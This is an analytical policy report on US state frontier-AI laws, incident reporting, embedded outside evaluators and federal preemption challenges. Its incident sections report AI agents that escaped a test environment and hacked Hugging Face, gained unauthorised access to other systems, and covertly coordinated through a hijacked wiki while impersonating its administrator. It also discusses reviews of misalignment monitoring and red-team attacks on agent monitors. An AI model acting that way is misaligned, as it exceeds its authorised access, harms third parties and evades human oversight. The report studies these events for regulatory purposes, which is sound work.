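| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Models covered | More than 10^26 operations | The same |
| Large developer | Revenue above $500 million | The same |
| Published framework and transparency reports | Yes | Yes |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger |
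| Who receives the reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Registration and fees | None | Disclosure statement every two years, and a share of the office's costs |
| Detailed rules | No general power to add duties | Department may write rules and consider further reporting duties |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | None in the act |
| Outside audits | None | None |
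| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first, $3 million for later ones |
| Enforcer | Attorney general | Attorney general, with the new office enforcing some provisions |

The most important difference between the two states' laws is that New York's department can write rules. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, describes some of the act's provisions as a marked departure from California's despite the shared definitions. If an incident exposes a gap in the reporting duty, California's legislature has to pass another bill, while New York's department, which already supervises banks and insurers, can probably close much of the gap by regulation. The fee also gives the department's new office a source of funding, which New York City's hiring law never gave its enforcers.

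Davis Polk notes that the New York office can accept compliance with a federal rule in place of the state's incident reports. California's act has a similar provision, so both states prepared for at least some overlap with federal law.

### Illinois and the spread of the model

Illinois became the third state with a frontier AI law on 6 July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. It is the first state to require audits of developers. Large developers must hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). These audits can reveal that a company broke its own promises, but may not reveal whether those promises were too weak.

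The Illinois law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its duties to publish a framework and undergo audits start a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The law also reserves AI regulation to the state, so Chicago could not add its own rules.

Unlike New York, Illinois included whistleblower provisions. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes confidential channels for employees to report safety concerns.

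IAPP, a privacy professionals' association, calls New York's amendment "a remarkably rapid example of the Sacramento Effect", meaning that other states adopt California's rules. Illinois's sponsors said they based their bill on the California and New York laws. Dougherty (2026) reports that lawmakers put the three states' combined share of the US AI market at about 40%. Davis Wright Tremaine argues that the similar laws already amount to a national standard, because developers release the same models everywhere. The drafters credit each other's laws and California's expert report, but they do not appear to have credited the biometric, student data or hiring laws with any provision.

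New York and Illinois could not have learned much from California's results. New York adopted its amendment less than three months after SB 53 took effect, and Pritzker signed the Illinois bill 15 days before OpenAI disclosed the first incident to test California's law. The low cost of compliance better explains why these laws spread, as it does for general privacy laws, since a developer that has written a framework for California can reuse most of it. The Illinois audit requirement fits this explanation less well because it adds a recurring cost that the earlier laws avoided. It still passed, by a vote that MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* (2026) describes as overwhelming.

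No fourth state appears to have enacted a comparable law by early December 2026. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* counts bills in Michigan and Massachusetts as part of an emerging consensus around published safety frameworks. Ryan (2026) reports in *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown* that Massachusetts legislators want the strictest safeguards of any state, and that OpenAI has warned their proposal would cause confusion.

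### Voluntary verification under SB 813

Newsom signed SB 813, another California law on AI developers, on 9 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. It deals with *independent verification organisations*, outside bodies that the state recognises as competent to assess the risks of AI systems. The state's Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to write the application requirements, approval criteria and suspension procedures for these organisations. The agency must also convene working groups of safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies to help identify standards.

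The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), lets a verifier accept payment from the company it assesses, but only at market rates and on terms that don't depend on the result. The company must not control the verifier or its conclusions. Each verifier must report every year to the agency and the legislature on its methods and any change in its funding that bears on its independence. It may redact trade secrets and security details.

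No developer has to use a verifier. The law's main legal effect is on lawsuits over harm caused by AI, in which the fact that a company had an audit done to a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action".

An earlier draft offered developers much more. The summary in LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813* describes a legal presumption that could have protected them from liability in lawsuits over certified models. Suppose criminals use a certified model to empty a woman's bank account, and she sues the developer for carelessness. Under the earlier draft, she could have had to overcome a presumption in the developer's favor. Under the final law, the developer can tell the jury about its audit, and she can reply that the auditor never tested for fraud.

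Dropping the presumption protects victims from a certificate that turns out to be worth little, but it also removes most of a developer's reason to pay for one. The most likely early customers may be developers that need an audit for Illinois. SB 813 directs the agency to accept audits made for similar requirements where practicable.

Other parts of the bill also shrank. The January 2026 version would have created a state AI Standards and Safety Commission, according to the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026), which lists the organisation Fathom as the bill's sponsor. The final text gives the work to the existing agency. Newsom signed a companion bill, AB 1405, the same day. It creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence and transparency, according to CIO Dive.

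### The first complaint under SB 53

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. The group said OpenAI had rated the model a high cybersecurity risk but released it without the safeguards it had promised for that rating in its own framework. OpenAI told Nolan (2026) it was "confident in our compliance". The group's founder, Tyler Johnston, called the alleged breach especially embarrassing because the act requires developers to do little more than keep their own promises.

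The dispute was partly about whether the framework's wording was clear. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release. Its argument is reasonable, but an enforcer would still have to prove that a company broke a promise the company wrote itself. Nolan reports that the attorney general's office said only that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws. No case under SB 53 appears to have followed.

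### The Hugging Face attack

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI announced that its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The California Department of Justice's later *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026) alleges that hundreds of agents took part over about two and a half days, and that OpenAI learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it days later.

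SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the incident. KQED reports that the act covers incidents that kill, injure or cause catastrophic harm, and excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. The exclusion is arguably narrower, since it applies to tests designed to make a model deceive its developer, and a test of hacking skill may not be one. Even if the exclusion did not apply, the state would have had to show that the agents deceived OpenAI and that this materially raised the risk of a catastrophe. The Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, that the act "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

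The public therefore learned of the attack from OpenAI and from outside investigators whom it admitted on limited terms. They agreed not to examine whether the company had acted properly on what it knew. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (2026). OpenAI then asked California to strengthen SB 53, and Fortune (2026) reports that it wanted the rules to go beyond reporting.

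Officials in states without a frontier law also responded. The Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026) and attorneys general from several other states wrote to OpenAI on 4 August, complaining that the company had never confirmed that its supposedly isolated environment was isolated.

### Two lawsuits under older law

California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation in August and subpoenaed OpenAI in late September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued in San Francisco on 16 November. The first page of the complaint cites the state's public nuisance law and Unfair Competition Law but not SB 53. California also uses the Unfair Competition Law to enforce its student privacy act.

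The state alleges that OpenAI promised careful monitoring and secure test environments while breaking its own internal policies. These claims resemble a breach of SB 53's duty to follow a published framework, but Bonta probably had practical reasons to rely on older law. SB 53 lets him seek a fine, while the older laws let a judge order OpenAI to change its practices. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that he also wants the company to give up profits from the risky conduct. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the suit singles out the company for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified.

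The complaint alleges that OpenAI has admitted to the attorney general that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It also alleges that the company answered subpoenas with little more than public material and redacted messages. No court has tested these allegations. If the figure is right, the state got it through an investigation because California's reporting system, which was meant to produce such evidence, did not cover most or all of the events.

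A few days before Bonta's suit, four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the Unfair Competition Law. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) asks for court orders but not damages. The companies will probably argue first that the groups cannot sue because they have not lost money or property.

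The Office of Emergency Services does not appear to have published how many incident reports it has received. Until it publishes its first annual summary, outsiders cannot tell whether developers had few reportable incidents, failed to report incidents or reported them in confidence. Bonta's suit is the strongest official action against a frontier developer so far, and no state appears to have collected a penalty under a frontier law.

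### California's proposed changes

In September Newsom ordered state agencies to draw up new safety plans, reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). Wiener told Pho that the governor should have signed the original bill. It would have required a shutdown mechanism and faster reports, though nobody can know whether it would have prevented the attack.

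The resulting recommendations, published on 18 November, go further than SB 1047 in some respects. The state would set baseline safety standards itself and require independent testing throughout a model's training, development and use, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Companies would have to report more types of incidents and prepare verified shutdown procedures, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The state could also cap *recursive self-improvement*, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

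Most of these powers would need new legislation, and Newsom leaves office in January 2027. If legislators adopt the recommendations, California will have moved in under two years from letting developers write their own safety rules to writing the basic ones itself. New York and Illinois, whose laws take effect in January 2027, would then be enforcing a version of the approach that California had decided was too weak.

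## Which mechanisms carry over to general-purpose models

California's proposals would add standards, outside tests and shutdown orders to a law that so far relies on developers' own promises. Legislators who want to enforce these rules can borrow mechanisms from older laws on fingerprints, student data and hiring. But a mechanism that worked on restaurants or school suppliers may not work on a company that trains AI models.

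### The argument for transfer

The case for borrowing a mechanism has three premises:

1. The mechanism changed what companies did in its original sector.
2. Whatever caused that change is also present when the regulated company develops general-purpose models.
3. Nothing new about these models cancels the effect.

If all three are true, the mechanism will probably change how model developers behave. For most mechanisms, though, there is little evidence that they changed conduct even in their own sector. Illinois employers started asking for consent as lawsuits multiplied, and breach notification laws cut identity theft caused by data breaches by about 6%. Nobody has measured whether California's ban on selling pupils' data changed anything. Missing evidence doesn't mean a mechanism failed, and even a clear failure carries over to general-purpose models only if its cause is present there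 too. New York City's poor record with bias audits, for example, does not show that audits of model developers will also do poorly.

Three questions help to check whether the cause of a success is present in the new setting. Can anyone identify a violation? Does someone able to act learn of it? Can the party under the duty prevent it? A company that cares only about money obeys a rule if obeying costs less than the penalty it expects, which is:

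chance that someone able to act learns of the violation × chance of proving it × sum owed

A Chicago restaurant that scans 40 workers' fingerprints without releases owes $40,000 for negligence, and the missing forms are nearly conclusive proof. With a one-in-four chance that a worker sues, the restaurant expects to lose about $10,000, far more than the cost of collecting 40 signatures. Under SB 53, California's law on frontier developers, the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. With a one-in-five chance that the attorney general learns of a broken promise and an even chance of proving it, the developer expects to lose at most $100,000, which a company with yearly revenue of $500 million takes in in less than two hours.

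Bad publicity and court orders add to the pressure in both cases. But if a company cannot prevent a violation, a larger penalty will not make it more careful, and it may withdraw the product instead.

### Suits, penalties and duties of care

Private suits with statutory damages worked in Illinois because each violation was a missing form. Workers knew whether anyone had asked for their consent, and the fixed damages made their cases worth a lawyer's time. Some of what model developers do fits this pattern. If a company turns the recorded speech of 100,000 Illinois users into voiceprints without written releases, it owes them $100 million for negligence, and a court can decide this without examining the model.

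The pattern does not hold when the complaint is about a model's answers. If one user gets dangerous medical advice and another reads a false accusation against a neighbour, their cases have little in common, so lawyers cannot easily combine them. The developer also cannot prevent every wrong answer from a program that responds to whatever people type. Even when the complaint is about data, people often do not know they have a claim. Few people whose online photographs a developer uses for training will ever find out, just as few knew about Clearview before a newspaper exposed it.

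Attorney general enforcement has the opposite strengths. One office cannot pursue thousands of restaurants over their time clocks, but only a handful of companies train the most capable models, and an attorney general can identify all of them. An attorney general can also demand documents before suing, as California's did with OpenAI. But attorneys general usually lack a steady supply of information and people who understand it.

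Colorado repealed its duty of care before it took effect, so there is no record of how such a duty works in practice. Applying one to model developers would require courts to decide what a careful developer would have done, and experts disagree on this. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that researchers have no agreed way to test whether more capable AI systems would try to escape human control. A court could still recognise gross neglect, such as running no tests, but it would struggle to judge whether a developer had run the right ones.

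### Bans, contracts and notices

A company can easily obey a ban on selling or reusing data, because it controls its own conduct. But secret training is as hard to detect as a secret sale, since outsiders can rarely tell from a model's answers whether it was trained on a particular school's essays. Enforcing a ban on how developers use data therefore requires someone with access to their records. Bans on what customers do with a model are even harder to enforce. A developer can watch for forbidden uses on its own servers, but not once customers have downloaded the model and run it on theirs.

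Purchasing conditions carry over to any public body that buys a chatbot. A state university or hospital could get a model developer to make promises as specific as those Illuminate Education made to New York's schools. A single school district has little leverage over a company with hundreds of millions of users, so districts would have to bargain together, as they already do with the shared model contract. But a contract protects only the agency that signed it, so it would not help a stranger whose server an AI agent breaks into.

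The deployer should provide notices and appeals. An employer knows whom it rejected and can reconsider the application, while the developer of the underlying model does not know who applied. The developer should supply the documents the employer needs to explain the decision, as Colorado's rewritten act requires of developers that market or license a product for such decisions.

### Incident reports

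Breach notification has the best evidence of any mechanism in the older laws. A breach happens on a particular date, the company can usually recognise it, and notifying people by letter costs little. Losing control of an AI agent can also be a definite event. SB 53's definition was too narrow to cover the attack on Hugging Face, but legislators can broaden it.

A developer cannot report an incident it does not know about, and this problem is harder to fix. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of its models' cybersecurity tests and found three cases in which a model had gained unauthorised access to someone else's system. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the search missed a set of transcripts. Staff came across them in August while collecting material for METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, and found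 a fourth case, from January. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts. Anthropic's model Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that an initial filter flagged, and the scan found no other case as serious.

The second search shows that a large developer can look for incidents thoroughly. But it relied on one of the company's own models to judge transcripts from the company's models, so a regulator might want an outsider to check a sample.

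Some developers may also know about incidents and not report them. Moody (2026) describes how OpenAI's agents took over an old German-language wiki, used it as a message board to collaborate on tasks, and impersonated its administrator. OpenAI apparently knew about this for months before it became public. A reporting duty would have to start from the date a reasonable search would have found the incident, or companies would benefit from not looking.

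### Audits and outside evaluators

New York City's bias audits had three main weaknesses. Employers decided whether the law covered them, auditors often could not get data from employers and vendors, and no result counted as a failure. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI let outside evaluators work inside their companies. No state law required this, but the arrangements show which of those weaknesses better access can fix.

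Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team would get access similar to employees'. Six people received company laptops, office space and internal tools, and Anthropic encouraged staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. Anthropic gave up the right to veto METR's reports. It can still remove information in narrow categories fixed beforehand, such as customer data, legal advice and the design of its models. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

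OpenAI announced its own programme a month later, with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes its own findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays, according to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says it will examine whether OpenAI's models try to subvert the controls on them or on their successors. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a shorter project on the quality of OpenAI's internal tests.

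| Engagement | Staff and length | What the evaluators could see | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR on misalignment at Anthropic, October 2026 | Three authors | Anthropic's internal risk report only | Anthropic could veto or redact, and did neither |
| METR on automated research at Anthropic, November 2026 | About 2.5 full-time staff for 11 weeks | About 15 interviews and internal data | Anthropic could redact, and METR could disclose that it had |
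| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Training, tests and internal use, within an agreed scope | OpenAI can redact and ask for delays, and Apollo may explain its limits |
| Transluce at OpenAI | On site for six weeks | OpenAI's internal alignment tests | OpenAI can redact and ask for delays |

Developers still choose the scope of outside assessments. In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outsiders employee-level access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers thought the programme fell far short of this. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) welcomed the choice of assessors but reached the same conclusion. By 4 December, Apollo was complaining that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, which could leave the group unable to reach a definite finding,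 according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*. A developer can avoid a finding by restricting access partway through an assessment, much as an employer in New York can avoid an audit by giving its software slightly less weight in its decisions.

Access is much better than under the hiring law, and it has already produced findings. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* recommends that auditors should at least be able to question a system themselves and see its answers. It notes that such tests cannot show whether a developer follows good practice, which people on site can check. METR also lists two projects in 2026 in which testers spent three weeks attacking the systems that monitor AI agents at Anthropic and at OpenAI, and found new vulnerabilities at both companies.

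Anthropic's research speed is the clearest example of the value of access. In August 2026 Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR, which read the private version, calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

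Redaction limits what the public can learn from outside evaluations. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, so readers have to trust METR. It helps that METR can describe the redactions. In March, its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) listed five of them by stated reason and judged whether each was appropriate. A state could reduce the problem by requiring evaluators to send the unredacted report to a regulator in confidence. California already exempts developers' incident reports from its public records law and could treat these reports the same way.

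Wider access also increases the risk of theft, because each additional evaluator is another place from which thieves can steal secrets. METR reported two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key to publicly available models, though METR believes nobody reached sensitive information.

There is also no settled system for funding independent evaluation, and no standard for what evaluators should see or how they should report, as Anthropic concedes in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). METR takes no money from Anthropic, though it accepted free use of the company's models, and it raised about $71 million in funding commitments in six months. Anthropic's other large partner is the consulting firm Accenture, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. Accenture also helps businesses adopt AI, so it will find it harder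 to publish a damning report on such a large partner than METR will, as a non-profit that takes no fee.

### What METR found in October

The engagement with the least access produced the clearest example of the missing standard. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argued that, as of July, there was little risk of catastrophic harm from *misalignment*, meaning models pursuing aims their developer did not intend. It broke the argument into claims that a reader can dispute one by one, such as the claim that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities.

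Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, gave METR's best guess that the risk was low, as Anthropic had claimed, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do great harm rather than because Anthropic's safeguards or training had worked. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples left out of the public version made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

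METR's best guess is that Anthropic would pass a rule requiring risk to be low, but on the same review it would fail a rule requiring the developer to demonstrate that risk is low. Neither rule exists, so the review had no consequences, just as a low impact ratio had none in New York City. In May, METR (2026) had already found that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Anthropic also sets its own threshold for automated research and can change it, and the August report lists an updated threshold among the changes to the company's safety policy.

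The review's reassuring conclusion may also soon be out of date. It depends on the limits of the models Anthropic had in July, and by the time the review appeared, METR had published an evaluation of another model, Claude Opus 5.5. The yearly audits that Illinois will require could easily describe models that the company has already replaced.

Lam, Davidovic and colleagues (2024), in *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, draw partly on experience of auditing under New York City's hiring law. They recommend that accredited auditors apply public criteria, reach a clear outcome and publish at least part of the audit. They also prefer auditors to verify a company's own tests rather than run new ones, partly because auditors cannot judge their own work impartially. That approach suits hiring software, where everyone agrees on how to calculate a selection rate, better than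 frontier models, where the company's tests may be the weakest part. Cotra doubts that auditors have much to verify yet, since companies do not make standardised, falsifiable claims about risk. The claims in Anthropic's report are a step in that direction, but no other developer has to make the same ones.

### The mechanisms compared

| Mechanism | Can anyone identify a violation? | Does someone able to act learn of it? | Can the company prevent it? | Evidence | Verdict for model developers |
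|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private suits with statutory damages | Yes for missing consent, rarely for bad answers | Often not, if the data came from the web | Yes for consent | Illinois employers sought consent as suits multiplied | Carries over for data collection |
| Attorney general penalties | Yes, with subpoenas | Through complaints, reports or the press | Yes, if the duty is specific | Texas settlements, and a pending suit against OpenAI | Carries over well, since there are few companies |
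| Use bans | Yes, with access to records | Rarely | Yes for its own use of data, not for customers' uses | No case yet on California's student data bans | Unproven |
| Purchasing conditions | Yes, by comparing promises with practice | Usually only after a breach | Yes | New York's settlement with Illuminate | Carries over for public buyers |
| Mandatory audits | Only against a set standard | Yes, if the auditor reports to a regulator | Yes, if the standard is clear | New York City's few audits, and METR's reviews | Carries over with a new design |
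| Duties of care | Mostly after harm | Mostly after harm | In part | None, because Colorado's never took effect | Unknown |
| Notice and appeal rights | Yes | Only if the person knows about the software | The deployer can, the developer cannot | None yet for the newest rules | Belongs with deployers |
| Incident reporting | Yes, with a broad definition | Yes, if the developer looks | Yes, the failure to report | Breach laws cut the resulting identity theft by about 6% | Carries over best |

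### A biased model inside a résumé screener

Suppose a software firm builds a résumé screener on a general-purpose model that it rents from a developer. The firm instructs the model to score each applicant's communication skills and sells the screener to a hotel chain. The model gives lower scores to people whose phrasing suggests they learned English as adults, and the hotels reject many experienced cleaners who were born abroad.

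The hotel chain owes the clearest duty. It made the hiring decisions, and disparate impact law requires it to show that the cleaning job calls for what the score measures. The screening firm may also be liable, either as the hotels' agent under the theory in *Mobley v. Workday* or under California's civil rights regulations. The model's developer probably owes the applicants nothing. If it did not market the model for hiring, Colorado's act does not require it to provide documents, and the frontier laws deal with catastrophes.

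The screening firm can best prevent the harm because it chose the task and can test the result without seeing inside the model. It could write 1,000 pairs of résumés that differ only in phrasing and count how often the non-native speaker's version scores lower. If phrasing made no difference and no pair tied, the count should be about 500, with a standard deviation of about 16. A count of 600 would be more than six standard deviations away, which would almost never happen by chance. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* recommends thinking about audits this way. The starting assumption that the tool is fair works like a legal presumption, and whoever challenges it has the burden of proof.

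The screening firm should have the duty to test, and the hotel chain should answer for the results. The developer should have to disclose the weaknesses it knows about and announce changes to the model, because an update can invalidate earlier tests. The same model may also run inside 30 screeners, so one flaw can shut the same people out of a whole industry while each employer sees only its own applicants. That justifies requiring the developer to investigate when several customers report the same problem, but not making it answer for every instruction a customer writes.

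### A dangerous capability and no victim

Suppose a large developer finds in its own tests that a new model can guide a beginner through making a dangerous virus. It releases the model with weak safeguards, and nothing happens for six months.

Private individuals have no obvious way to sue over a developer's safety failures. California's and New York's frontier laws don't allow such suits, California's Unfair Competition Law requires a private plaintiff to have lost money or property, and federal courts generally require a concrete injury. Illinois lets people sue over a fingerprint scan taken without a consent form, even if they suffered no other harm. That approach is harder to apply to a dangerous model because the model threatens everyone, rather than violating one person's right to refuse a scan. If each of California's roughly 39 million residents could claim $1,000, one skipped precaution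 could cost the developer $39 billion.

The attorney general could seek a penalty under SB 53 if the developer's published framework promised strong safeguards for such a model and the developer broke that promise, but could not sue over the capability itself. If the framework made no such promise and the company told the truth, the release was probably lawful under the act. The bill that Newsom vetoed and the first version of New York's RAISE Act would have banned a release that posed an unreasonable risk. California's public nuisance claim against OpenAI might offer another route, but that case follows an actual attack.

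Officials might not hear about the model either. A capability that has harmed nobody does not count as a critical safety incident, so no incident report is due. The developer must summarise its risk assessment when it releases the model, but a company that kept the model for internal use would mention the danger only in a confidential summary to the Office of Emergency Services. To cover this case, a law has to specify the precaution a developer must take before release, and an official has to be able to check it.

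### Catastrophic risk and enforcement capacity

There is a good case that the sector laws offer few lessons about catastrophes. They deal with small, frequent harms, so officials can count violations, impose fines and adjust a rule that does not work. A catastrophic failure may happen only once, and a fine would come too late and might exceed what the developer could pay, as damages did with Clearview. Auditors also cannot calculate the risk of losing control of a model as easily as they can calculate an impact ratio. Cotra adds that a model may score well on a safety benchmark only because training taught it to do well on that benchmark.

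Any rule about catastrophic risk still needs officials who can receive, understand and act on information, and the sector laws show how often governments fail to provide such officials. New York City's enforcers overlooked possible violations in files that were mostly short tables of selection rates, whereas Anthropic's August risk report has more than 65 pages on misalignment alone. Frequent incidents, such as agents escaping from tests, may also precede rare disasters, and officials can count these incidents much as they count data breaches.

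The reply is right about enforcement, but it does not supply the missing standard, because legislatures cannot learn from laws on fingerprints or hiring how much risk of a disaster to accept or which test would reveal that risk. States can hire capable people before anyone settles those questions, but so far they have budgeted very little for it. METR's study of automated research at one company took the equivalent of one person working for about 27 weeks. Colorado budgeted about 21 weeks of one employee's time for the first year of carrying out its entire AI act.

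## Challenging state AI laws without an act of Congress

Three states are also defending AI laws in court against Elon Musk's xAI, and the Justice Department has supported the company in two of the cases. A president cannot repeal a state law, and an executive order mainly instructs the president's own officials. Without a new law from Congress, the executive branch can sue a state or join a company's suit, attach conditions to federal grants, or interpret existing federal statutes so that they conflict with state rules.

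### Executive Order 14365

President Trump signed the executive order *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* on 11 December 2025. It calls for a "minimally burdensome" national standard and criticises only one state law by name, Colorado's 2024 act on AI discrimination.

The order gave the attorney general 30 days to create an AI Litigation Task Force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws that conflict with this policy. It also gave the Commerce Department until 11 March 2026 to publish a list of "onerous" state laws. The list had to include laws that require AI models to alter truthful outputs and laws that may compel companies to disclose information in violation of the Constitution. The second category could include frontier laws, which rely on published safety frameworks and incident reports.

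Two of the order's other instructions depend on that list. States on it would lose "non-deployment" funds, meaning money for purposes other than building networks, under the Broadband Equity, Access and Deployment programme, which Congress created in 2021 to extend fast internet connections. The Federal Communications Commission also has to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws, but its 90 days to do so start only when Commerce publishes the list. Commerce had still not published it when the law firm Jenner & Block wrote *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (2026), some weeks after the department's deadline.

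Agencies must also consider whether they can refuse discretionary grants to states with conflicting AI laws unless the states promise not to enforce those laws while the grant lasts. A state with a five-year grant could then keep its law but not enforce it for five years.

The main legal obstacle is that Congress controls federal spending, so an agency can attach only the conditions that a statute allows. The Supreme Court also held in *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987) that conditions on grants should relate to the purpose of the programme. The order requires Commerce to explain how differing state AI laws threaten broadband projects, probably to establish that connection, although a rule on hiring software has little to do with laying cable.

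The order also directed White House advisers to draft a law for Congress, which led to recommendations in March 2026. The order barred the draft from overriding otherwise lawful state rules on child safety, data centres or states' own use of AI. These exceptions apply only to the proposal, so the task force can still challenge a state child safety law.

### The Federal Trade Commission's deception theory

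The order also directed the Federal Trade Commission to explain when federal law on deceptive business practices overrides state AI laws. The commission published a proposed policy statement on 1 July 2026, nearly four months late. Under the proposal, the commission would act against companies that distort a system's outputs toward undisclosed aims instead of what users request or reasonably expect (Arnold & Porter, 2026).

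The FTC argues that people use AI to get accurate answers, so a company that secretly makes the answers less accurate deceives them, even if it does so to comply with a state law. Because the company cannot obey both state and federal law, the FTC argues, the state law is "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme", which is a form of conflict preemption.

Suppose a state requires developers to prevent discrimination in lending software, and a developer adjusts its program to approve more applicants from a poor district. A bank that expected a pure forecast of repayment could say that the developer had deceived it, but there would be no deception if the developer had told the bank about the adjustment. The FTC's own summary, *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), accepts that truthful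 statements about a model's aims may avert the problem. If disclosure lets the developer obey both the state law and the federal ban on deception, the two do not necessarily conflict.

The summary also uses Colorado's "recently revised" act as its example. But the revision dropped the duty to prevent discrimination, and a company can meet the remaining duties without changing what its model produces.

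Even if the theory is sound, the commission's policy statement does not bind courts or displace state law. Steptoe, another law firm, points out that the commission framed it as guidance rather than a rule. Such a statement only tells companies how an agency plans to enforce a statute. To displace a state law, the commission would have to issue a binding regulation within its powers or persuade a judge that the federal statute itself conflicts with the state law.

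EPIC (2026) told the commission that it lacks authority to preempt state laws and had not shown how complying with those laws deceives anyone. The digital rights group EFF (2026) objected on First Amendment grounds, arguing that the statement would let federal officials decide which AI answers are accurate enough. It also warned that the vague wording makes it easier for officials to pressure developers informally. Such pressure may be the statement's main practical effect, since a cautious company might give in to avoid a costly investigation even if it expected to win.

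Public comments closed on 31 July 2026. The commission does not appear to have adopted a final version by early December.

### xAI's three lawsuits

A company that challenges a new law usually asks first for a *preliminary injunction*, which suspends enforcement while the case continues. The company must show that it will probably win, that it would otherwise suffer harm that no later judgment could repair, and that the balance of harms and the public interest favour suspending enforcement. A judge can therefore refuse an injunction without deciding whether the law is constitutional.

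| | California | Colorado | Minnesota |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | AB 2013, on disclosing training data | 2024 act on AI discrimination, since replaced | HF 1606, on AI tools that create fake nude images |
| xAI sued | 29 December 2025 | 9 April 2026 | 27 July 2026 |
| Arguments | Free speech, trade secrets, vagueness | Free speech, equal protection, interstate commerce, due process | Free speech |
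| Trial court | Denied an injunction on 4 March 2026 | Approved an agreed stay on 27 April 2026 | Denied an injunction on 4 September 2026 |
| Latest step | Ninth Circuit heard the appeal on 18 November 2026 | Waiting for the state's final rules | Eighth Circuit suspended the law on 2 October 2026 |

### Free speech and disclosure

The First Amendment protects companies' speech as well as individuals', but it doesn't protect all speech equally. A law that restricts speech because of its content must usually serve a compelling interest by narrow means, and few laws pass that test. A law that requires a business to disclose plain facts about its product faces a much easier test.

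California's AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI to publish high-level summaries of their training data. It covers models released since 2022, even those no longer in regular use (PPC Land, 2026). xAI argued that the law compels speech, takes its trade secrets without compensation and is too vague to follow. Judge Bernal found the company unlikely to succeed on any of these claims (AI Law Wiki, *XAI v Bonta*). He accepted that training data could be a trade secret, but found that xAI had not shown that its datasets or methods were more sensitive than its competitors' (Tech News Day, *Judge rejects xAI bid to block California AI training data transparency law*).

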